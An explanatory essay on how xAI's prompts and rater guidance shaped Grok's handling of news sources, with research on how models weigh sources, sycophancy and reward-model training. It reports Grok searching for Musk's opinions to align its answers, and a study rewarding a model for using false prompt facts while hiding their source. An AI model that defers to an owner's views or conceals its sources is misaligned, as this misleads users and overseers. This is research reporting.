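Grok's live answers from different dates can't show the effect of a prompt change alone, because between May and mid-July xAI changed the prompts, released a new model, and had a different set of news articles and posts to search. Rerunning old prompts avoids this problem. If the underlying model stays the same and only the prompt changes, a consistent difference between answers must come from the prompt. The Times also collected thousands of answers (New England Public Media, 2025), so it probably asked each question many times. This matters because a model can answer the same question differently on different days.

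The design can't show which sentence in a prompt changed the answers. The July 6 revision changed Grok's instructions on how to search, how to treat the media and what it could assert, all in one evening. Separating their effects would require adding the lines one at a time. The design also can't recreate what people saw on X if xAI was using unpublished lines as well, as its account of the Hitler posts implies. A shift to the right doesn't by itself show that answers became less accurate, because many survey questions ask about values, and an answer that moves away from a mistaken left-wing claim has improved.

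The Times also tested a business version of Grok that lacked the editorial instructions. The Decoder calls it "Unprompted Grok" and reports that its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. That suggests much of the slant came from the prompt and that xAI could have removed it quickly. However, this version may still have had some instructions. By November 2025, xAI's repository included text that the company inserts ahead of whatever an API customer writes, and it may already have been doing so when the Times ran its test.

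#### An answer that changed overnight

In one of the article's examples, a user on X asked Grok on July 10, 2025, for the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok named misinformation and disinformation, and Latin Times quotes it citing the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report and a list of top risks by the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Musk apologized for the answer and promised to "fix that by morning". According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Grok named low fertility rates the next morning, a theme Musk often raises.

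Neither answer is false, because the question combines a forecast with a judgment about what matters most. Grok's first answer had a weakness, since expert rankings record what worries experts rather than measure danger. The July 11 line about secondary sources might lead Grok to discount such rankings, but that wouldn't be a reason to choose fertility, which none of the reported instructions mention. That preference must have come from somewhere else. xAI may have added an unpublished line, or Grok may have picked up the preference from Musk's posts, which it was searching that week.

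### Searching for the owner's opinion

On July 11, Willison asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard tried a similar question, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*. Grok also looked up Musk's views when other users asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

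Willison doubted that Grok had a hidden instruction to consult Musk's views, because it readily repeated its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned them. He guessed that Grok "knows" xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, so when somebody asks for its opinion, its reasoning often leads to Musk's. Two observations fit this guess. Another user's Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". And when Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, then produced a table of arguments from both sides despite the one-word limit. A standing instruction to consult Musk on the Middle East should have affected both wordings.

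xAI soon confirmed most of this. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company wrote that Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". By July 13, a comment in the prompt conceded that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. Two days later xAI added a line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

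The logs are better evidence than Grok's own explanation would be, because they record what Grok searched for and what it found. They still don't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer, since Grok might have answered "Israel" anyway and Willison ran the one-word question a few times at most. But they do show that a model can single out one person's posts as a source without being instructed to in the prompt, so an audit of the prompt alone would miss this behavior.

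In another July 15 line, xAI wrote that on questions about Grok's own identity, behavior and preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that Grok should rely on what it already knew. xAI had a good reason, since a web search had led Grok to adopt the name "MechaHitler" from a meme. But the rule also rejects accurate outside reporting. It is the opposite of the principle Musk had announced in May, that Grok should be more skeptical of "a source's own data about itself".

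### What xAI publishes now

For a while xAI was more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the X account and other products. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude app since August 2024, though without its tool descriptions. The institute found no such disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

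xAI then let the repository go stale. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, put the last change six months earlier and rated its responsiveness "inactive". In April, Willison had already called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise praised Anthropic in July for publishing them. It also moved xAI from fourth place to seventh, but that ranking covers 37 indicators and has little to do with prompts. xAI did release the code of its programming agent that month, including the agent's system prompt, as Willison (2026) reported. That is a different product from the chatbot people argue with on X.

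The most recent evidence about the chatbot's prompt is the unofficial copy dated February 17, 2026, when the repository had already stopped changing. If the copy is genuine, xAI had dropped the sentence about biased media, the instruction to find sources for all parties and the permission for politically incorrect claims. In their place, xAI had added instructions to present the relevant perspectives on questions of value without favoring one, and not to endorse parties blatantly. The copy still includes a version of the line about Musk. When Grok gives opinions on contentious topics that don't require a search, it must not search for or rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier Grok responses. Either the fix to the model hadn't fully worked, or xAI kept the line as a precaution.

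This was apparently the prompt for Grok 4.20, the version that Musk promoted a couple of weeks later as "BASED", internet slang for unapologetically frank. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes users comparing its answers with those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If Grok's answers did lean further right, the reason can't be an instruction to distrust the media, at least not one in the copied text. xAI has released newer models since, and the X account may have its own prompt, so the wording now used for most people's questions is not public.

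### Where Grok finds its sources

A developer can prompt a model to look for every side of a dispute, but the model will find only what its search tools return. The February 2026 copy of Grok's prompt lists four tools for X, which search posts by keyword, search posts by meaning, find users and open threads. It lists two for text on the rest of the web, a search engine and the tool that summarizes pages. X's keyword search returns three posts by default and ranks "Top" posts first, so Grok sees a few prominent posts from a dispute on X unless it changes the settings.

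Citation counts show a similar tilt. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations with five chatbots. Of the 14,415 Grok conversations, dating from December 2024 to October 2025, 57% included sources. Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Most of its other leading sources were established news outlets, such as The New York Times, Forbes and The Guardian. Perplexity's citations were spread more evenly among its top sources, which were English Wikipedia (2,919 citations), Reddit (1,642) and the US National Institutes of Health (1,339).

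That averages about five citations of X for every Grok conversation with sources. The average is probably misleading, because Yan and colleagues also report that Grok conversations typically cite fewer than five sources in all. Some conversations must therefore cite X many times. Willison's one-word question brought back 19 posts.

These counts don't show that Grok trusted X more than newspapers. Yan and colleagues counted citations by website, so X has a single total while citations of the press are split among hundreds of sites. Grok shows X posts in a dedicated pane, and it's unclear how many of them contributed to an answer. People also choose which conversations to share, and some users presumably asked Grok about X posts, in which case citing X is correct. The data covers months before and after July 2025, so the totals can't show whether the lines about biased media changed anything.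 They do show that established news outlets remained among Grok's main sources in a period when xAI was telling it to be suspicious of them.

### Searching, reasoning and curated evidence

A developer can give a model the evidence instead of telling it which sources to distrust. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with letting models search or reason for themselves. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked information.

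For the curated condition, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize PolitiFact's articles, stored 24,451 summaries in a database, and gave the model the three, six or nine that best matched each claim. The right summary was among the top six 98% of the time.

They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims deserving the rating that it identifies. Macro F1 averages the results, counting all six ratings equally. Guessing at random among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. These scores are less bad than they look, because the measure treats rating a "Mostly False" claim "False" as just as wrong as rating it "True".

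| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model instead of a standard one | Gains averaged 0.06 where there were any; one Gemini model lost 0.03 |
| Web search added to GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search added to GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search added to Gemini 2.0 models | Lower than without search |
| Curated summaries added to standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |
| Curated summaries added to GPT-4o with search | +0.16 |
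| Curated summaries added to GPT-4o mini with search | +0.24 |

The curated summaries raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with them. The gains from web search were moderate on average, as DeVerna and colleagues say, but search greatly improved OpenAI's models and didn't improve Google's. The Gemini models almost never cited a page. These were early 2025 versions, and Gemini 3's strong scores on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions suggest that Google has since fixed the problem.

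The larger problem is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer the models had to give. A model could score nearly 0.90 by copying the label from the right summary. The test never required a model to reason from evidence to a verdict, so it can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited less by how they reason than by whether they have the right information. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have made the test fairer. Search had a milder form of the same problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and a new claim would have no such article.

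The result is still useful as a measure of how closely models follow the sources they are given. A model given a database of verdicts will mostly repeat them, so with PolitiFact's archive it is accurate by PolitiFact's standard. A developer could fill the database with somebody else's verdicts, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models would be less likely to repeat those.

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which sites OpenAI's search models cited. The sites tended to have high reliability ratings from NewsGuard and to lean left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. A site counted as left-leaning if Democrats shared it on Twitter more than Republicans did, so the label describes its audience, not its accuracy. The pattern could reflect a bias in the model or the search engine, or the sites with the best evidence on these claims may have more Democratic readers. A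 developer who blocked left-leaning sites to balance the list would lose many of those that NewsGuard rates highest. A developer who distrusts NewsGuard, whose ratings come from journalists, would need another way to judge which sites are accurate.

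## How models weigh one source against another

In DeVerna and colleagues' test of curated evidence, every summary came from one fact-checker, so the models never had to choose between sources. A chatbot that searches the web often has to, because a page may contradict another page or what the model learned in training. Researchers call both situations knowledge conflicts.

A model has no separate step for resolving conflicting claims unless its developer adds one. If its weights favor "54" as the number of countries in Africa and a page in the input gives "45", both affect how probable each number is, and the model may write either. The publisher's name is also in the input, so it can shift the probabilities, but a more reliable publisher's name won't necessarily shift them more.

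### Asking the same question twice

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a publisher's name affects a model's answers. The researchers asked models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a particular number, and asked, "What do you think now?"

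The researchers made each claim by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about a fifth of the claims were true. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and reliability, with reliability scores taken from a composite of several existing sets of ratings. The researchers paired outlets with claims at random, so a reliable outlet was no more likely to be right than an unreliable one. This separates the effect of the outlet's name from the effect of the number in the claim.

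P₁ is the model's first answer, P₂ is its second answer, T is the true answer and C is the outlet's claim. The size of the change is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the outlet's reliability. It is 1 if the trials fall in the same order when ranked by Δ as when ranked by reliability, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

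In an invented example, the true answer is 60, two models start at 50, and four outlets each claim the answer is 120.

| Outlet's reliability | Model A's new answer | Model A's change | Model B's new answer | Model B's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 110 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 5 | 70 | 20 |

Model A's source discernment is 1 and model B's is 0, yet model A is still badly wrong after it receives information from the best outlet. This is possible because the measure doesn't account for whether the claim is true.

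Truth discernment does take the true answer, T, into account. A claim's improvement is I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, which is positive if the claim, C, is closer to the truth than the model's first answer, P₁. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and I. For a model that starts at 50, the true claim of 60 has an improvement of 10 − 0 = 10, and the false claim of 120 has an improvement of 10 − 60 = −50. The model isn't given the true answer, so it can score well only if it has learned enough to recognize a better number.

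A model that adopted every claim would score far below zero on truth discernment. In the example, the five possible claims are 20, 30, 60, 120 and 180, and adopting them would change the answer by 30, 20, 10, 70 and 130. The answer would change least for the true claim and most for the worst one, and the score would be −1. A model therefore has to resist bad numbers to some extent to score near zero.

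### Results for 13 models

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. Source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. The table shows six of the models and how often each kept a correct first answer when an outlet contradicted it.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
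| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

The correlation probably understates how much outlets matter, because Δ doesn't adjust for the size of the answer. A question about millions of people can produce a bigger change than one about a percentage, regardless of the outlet, which pulls the correlation toward zero.

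Ashkinaze and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem, using pairs of trials with the same question and claim but outlets of different reliability. With ties counted as half, the more reliable outlet produced the bigger change in 51% or 52% of pairs, where chance is 50%. There must have been many ties, because the models left their answer unchanged in 48% of all trials. If 90% of pairs were ties, for instance, a score of 51% would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the bigger change in 60% of the rest. Even so, a reader would notice little difference between a model that scored 51% and one that ignored outlets.

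The weight models gave an outlet correlated only weakly with its popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, which is plausible because training text mentions famous outlets far more often than obscure ones.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer models had better truth discernment in all four pairs they compared, and larger models did in three of four. Source discernment showed no such trend. Two of the four larger models improved on their smaller versions, by less than 0.03, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. More factual knowledge can help a model detect incorrect numbers, but it doesn't necessarily include more knowledge of which outlets are careful. The source of a claim is also less useful to a model that already has the relevant fact, which may explain some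 of GPT-5's low source discernment.

In the study's survey, 299 American chatbot users agreed that reliable sources should shift a chatbot's answers more than unreliable ones (an average of 8.0 out of 9). They agreed slightly less (7.6) that a chatbot should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. A chatbot can't follow the second principle directly, because it can't tell in advance which of its answers are correct.

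### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model with low source discernment may rate outlets' reliability inaccurately, or it may rate them accurately but not use those ratings in its answers. To distinguish these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer, and told them to change their answers more for reliable outlets.

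The models' ratings of outlets' reliability agreed moderately with the composite ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation between a model's own ratings and the size of its changes was 0.46. This is far higher than any source discernment score in the main test, so the way the study measures change can't be the main reason those scores were so low. But a correlation of 0.46 is also well short of 1, so the models' changes often didn't match their own ratings.

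The 0.46 may be too high, however, because the model gave its rating after reading the claim, and an implausible number could have lowered both the rating and the change. If the ratings had depended only on the outlet, source discernment would have been roughly 0.19 (0.41 × 0.46). The actual figure with this prompt was 0.089, which suggests that the ratings also reflected something else, probably the claim.

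Asking for a rating first improved source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089, a small but real gain. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend including such instructions in deployed systems because they add almost no overhead. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, reports a similar experiment on questions about popular misconceptions. When the small open model gpt-oss-20b was told to assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before answering, its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

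In the main test, a user tells the model that "the outlet said the answer is 120", and a careful model might discount such hearsay whatever the outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked for this on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by presenting the claim as a search result instead, and found no significant change. But with 2,000 trials per model, the margin of error was about 0.04 either way, larger than the source discernment scores themselves. The check therefore rules out a large effect of hearsay, but source discernment could still have doubled when the claim came from a search result.

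### Two documents that disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about people, buildings and events that were invented, so the models had learned nothing about them. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers.

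The researchers first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named. They then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a government agency or a social media account, and measured again. The change in probability is the model's source preference. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 65% when a government agency supports it and a social media account supports the other answer, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

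The models largely agreed on which sources to prefer. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Both results can hold because the studies compared different things. All of Ashkinaze and colleagues' sources were news outlets, so always preferring a newspaper to a stranger would not have helped a model. To do well, it had to know which real newspapers were careful. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the name alone showed the type of source. Their models also had no earlier answer to keep or revise, and a shift in probability can reveal a preference too slight to change a final answer. The test measured consistency and had no external score for which source deserved more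 trust.

This suggests that a developer's instruction about newspapers as a class can affect a preference the model already has. But an instruction to trust one newspaper more than another depends on knowledge the model may lack or fail to use.

#### Repetition

Repetition can easily overturn the models' preference for institutions. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media account's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models preferred the account's answer, even though the second copy added no evidence. Repeating the table shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points, and showing identical tables from two accounts shifted it by 34. When the researchers instead put both accounts' names on a single table, the preference shifted by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the agency's answer.

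The models responded mainly to seeing the text twice, and hardly at all to learning that a second account agreed. They should have done the reverse, because only an independent report adds evidence. A search for a disputed claim often returns many versions of the same story. The effect could be smaller in a live chatbot, because those versions differ in wording, while the experiment repeated tables exactly.

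Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with and without the repeated table, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. Together, these reduced the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources from 33 points to 7.

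#### Preferences among real outlets

Models do prefer some real news outlets to others when the task prompts them to. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and ranked outlets similarly. A question about journalistic standards is practically a request to judge the outlet, whereas a question about a number isn't. This fits the finding that models can rate outlets moderately well but often don't use the ratings.

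The form of an outlet's name can matter as much as which outlet it is. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was labeled by name, but 53% of the time when it was labeled by its X handle. This result comes from one small model, but a chatbot that reads posts on X sees mostly handles. A developer's list of trusted outlets might therefore have less effect on how the chatbot treats those outlets' posts than on how it treats their articles.

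### Tests on newer models

The newest model that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which is now several versions old. Later studies have tested newer models, but they mostly vary how a prompt describes a source rather than compare real outlets that differ in reliability.

In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra, in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right. The researchers also varied the note's wording for the five open models. A hedged suggestion had the least effect, and attributing the answer to a "verified" source had the most.

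The models responded strongly to a description of authority that anyone could write. Some deference was reasonable because the prompt said the source had been verified, but the models gave up correct answers without seeing any evidence. A web page might have a similar effect if its publisher labeled it as verified. Kumar and Chopra didn't test a live search, but for some of the open models they put the note in a block labeled as a retrieved document, and those models still followed it.

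#### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The same training may not make models more careful about sources. Kumar and Chopra tested whether sycophancy and carelessness about sources can be separated inside a model.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations with and without an endorsement from a source, and called the difference the source direction. They found a user direction in the same way, from prompts in which the user claimed to be an expert. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. The table shows how many percentage points each removal changed the model's agreement with wrong answers.

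| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, removing the user direction only slightly reduced deference to a source. A model trained only to stand up to its users could therefore still defer to a bad web page. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

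*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) puts more emphasis on what the two tendencies share. It reports tests on the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. When a prompt stated what percentage of the time a source had been right, the models followed the source more as that percentage rose. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever seemed more trustworthy, usually the source.

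In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions that came from a user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 is harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, so a low rate of sycophancy isn't enough to show that a model weighs evidence well.

In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues then set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users. The models also became less responsive to credible sources, including those that were right. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind deference to sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the search for user-agreement weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so an overlap of a third suggests a partly shared mechanism. This is compatible with Kumar and Chopra's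 result. Changing one tendency can affect the other, but the overlap is small enough that correcting one would not fully correct the other.

#### Hearsay

Newer models also distinguish a plain statement from hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate the probability of a conclusion before and after reading one more sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Some prompts introduced the extra sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that".

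The extra sentence moved the estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of 15 setups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it moved them 2 to 9 points less when it came as hearsay. A smaller response to an anonymous report is sensible. But in several of the models, hearsay also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often. That is harder to defend, because an anonymous report that a festival is taking place may be weak evidence against rain, but it isn't evidence for it.

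### How the subject and the label matter

The weight a model gives a source also depends on the subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models rate obscure New Age statements, such as one about exploring the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy". In earlier research, people had found such statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Answering as themselves, all six models favored the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, without making them any more meaningful, four of the six favored the scientist. Guan tested only two statements of each kind, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little.

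Another of Guan's experiments gave the models the track records of two men in an invented village. One had correctly forecast the river's level in 18 of 20 weeks, and the other in 10 of 20. Each man then endorsed explanations of local events. One explanation was that goat pens had caused a summer fever, and another was that spirits of the burial ground had caused it.

Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence, on a scale of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the increase was at most 6 points, partly because the models gave them almost no credence to begin with. When Guan told the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the gap between the two kinds of explanation disappeared for only one of the five.

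Most of this is reasonable, because skill at forecasting a river is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits. It also shows that models can use a source's record when they are given it, as in Shapira and colleagues' test with stated percentages. The weak results for real outlets may therefore come partly from models having to recall an outlet's reputation instead of reading its record. A developer who wants a model to weigh newspapers by accuracy might do better to supply their correction records than to call them reliable or biased, though none of these studies tested that.

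A label can also change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed 40 model versions the same text, sometimes labeled as the model's own earlier answer and sometimes as another model's. Ratings averaged about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the text was labeled as the model's own. But in a matched test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test couldn't detect a small difference. The result is still a reason to measure a model's final answers as well as its ratings of a source.

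### What an instruction to distrust a source changes

In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Because models have habits like these, the instruction could have had less effect than its wording suggests. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard their preferences among sources was largely ineffective, although prompts did shift models' preferences among sellers on Amazon. If three newspaper articles repeat a claim and one post on X denies it, the repetition might influence Grok's answer more than the instruction does.

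The effect can also spread to sources that the instruction doesn't mention. When Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that warned models only about deferring to users, the models also became less likely to accept an answer from an expert or a textbook. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to treat a claim as evidence and weigh it by the source's reliability. The models got better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, but they changed their answers too much overall and abandoned correct answers more often. An instruction to distrust newspapers could likewise make a model less willing to accept any correction.

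Asking a model which source is more credible doesn't reliably reveal the effect. Schuster and colleagues asked models this question about pairs of sources and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer favored one source and the earlier choices had favored the other.

To measure whether an instruction to distrust newspapers works, a developer could keep the question and the text of a report fixed, change only the name of the source, and run each version with and without the instruction. Suppose that without it, the report changes the model's answer 40% of the time when attributed to a newspaper and 30% of the time when attributed to an anonymous X user. With it, the figures fall to 20% and 10%. A developer who looked only at the newspaper figures would conclude that the instruction had worked. But the gap between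 the two sources is still 10 points, so the instruction has made the model less responsive to reports in general, rather than to newspapers in particular. The test should include both true and false reports, because a model that rejects both loses information it needs.

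## How post-training and retraining carry a view of sources into the model

If an instruction in the prompt doesn't make a chatbot treat newspapers as unreliable, its developer can train the model to do so. The developer can write guidance for the people who rate answers, train a second model to imitate their ratings, or select and rewrite the text the chatbot learns from. Users sometimes find such an instruction in a system prompt, but training adds no readable instruction, and nobody can look up in the weights how much the model discounts newspaper reports.

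### From one rater's choice to a general discount

Suppose a user asks how many people died in a factory fire, and the model writes two answers: "Twelve people died, according to the Herald" and "Twelve people died, according to a local resident's post". A rater whose guidance warns against the press picks the second. This choice alone could mean that the rater dislikes the Herald or likes local residents. But over thousands of comparisons on different subjects, with different newspapers, the only thing the losing answers have in common is that they cite a newspaper.

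Human raters can't score every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, s. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are e^(s_A − s_B). In the table, which uses invented figures, the first two rows show raters' choices, and the third shows what the reward model would then predict if the effects of source and accuracy simply add up.

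| Comparison | Preferred answer | Odds | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post or newspaper, both answers right | Post, 80% of the time | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Right or wrong answer, same source | Right answer, 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Wrong answer with a post, or right answer with a newspaper | Wrong answer, 57% | 4 to 3 | 0.29 |

The simplest way for the reward model to fit these choices is to subtract 1.39 from the score of any answer that relies on a newspaper, including newspapers no rater saw. It then scores a wrong answer from a post slightly higher than a right answer from a newspaper, though no rater was asked to choose between those two.

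The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, this multiplies the chatbot's original odds of choosing the post by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16. A chatbot that originally chose posts and newspapers equally often would now choose the post 94% of the time, although raters preferred it only 80% of the time.

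The chatbot can also raise its score by using the newspaper's report without naming the newspaper, because the reward model sees only the text of the answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, produced a similar effect. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act on whatever false fact they put in a marked slot in its system prompt, then rewarded it for doing so without naming the prompt as the source. The model kept using these facts but mentioned the prompt less often, even in kinds of tasks the reward training had not covered. So if a chatbot cites fewer newspapers after training, that is weak evidence that it relies on them less.

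#### Raters that aren't people

CBS News explains that developers write detailed manuals for rating answers, and that human reviewers or AI systems apply them. When an AI system does the rating, one sentence in a manual can affect every comparison in a training run.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a way to train for accuracy without human ratings. One version checks answers against a reference collection, so the developer's view of sources enters through the choice of collection. A model whose answers are rated against Wikipedia will learn to agree with Wikipedia. The other version uses no collection and relies on signs of the model's own uncertainty, so it probably favors whatever the original training text stated most consistently.

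Training for accuracy could also change a model's apparent politics without anyone intending it. If politicians from one party make more false claims in a given period, a model that gets better at detecting false claims will contradict that party more often. A similar shift could appear if the developer took most of its examples of falsehoods from one side, so the shift alone doesn't show whether the model became more accurate or more biased.

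Users may be another source of ratings. xAI's privacy policy allows it to develop its service using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give Grok's answers. But xAI does not directly address what role such data plays in training, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. If xAI trains Grok on these ratings, Grok could learn its users' dislike of certain outlets even if xAI writes no guidance about them.

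### What xAI told its raters

xAI calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described the company's internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A training document told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It gave them ten principles for rating answers, including "be unbiased" and "do not follow popular narratives uncritically". It also listed topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism.

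The document included sample answers, some marked as "a shining example of what Grok should be" and others as violations. If a user asked whether white people can be affected by racism, Grok was supposed to answer with "a hard yes", and an answer about the impact of racism on marginalized groups was a violation. An answer about the US "border crisis" was supposed to include public criticism of the government's efforts.

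None of the reported guidance names an outlet to distrust. "Do not follow popular narratives uncritically" comes closest, and a tutor could apply it to newspapers, viral posts or both. But guidance about conclusions can still teach a model to trust some sources less. Some scholars define racism as a system that disadvantages minorities, and tutors would tend to rate an answer based on their work below a "hard yes". If that happened often enough, Grok could learn to rely less on such scholars even on questions where their definition doesn't matter.

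Some of the guidance was sound for debunked claims. Tutors were supposed to mark down answers claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". However, a project on "political neutrality" that xAI started in late 2024 partly aimed to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that people might dismiss as conspiracy theories. A tutor rating an answer about a debunked claim could have followed either instruction.

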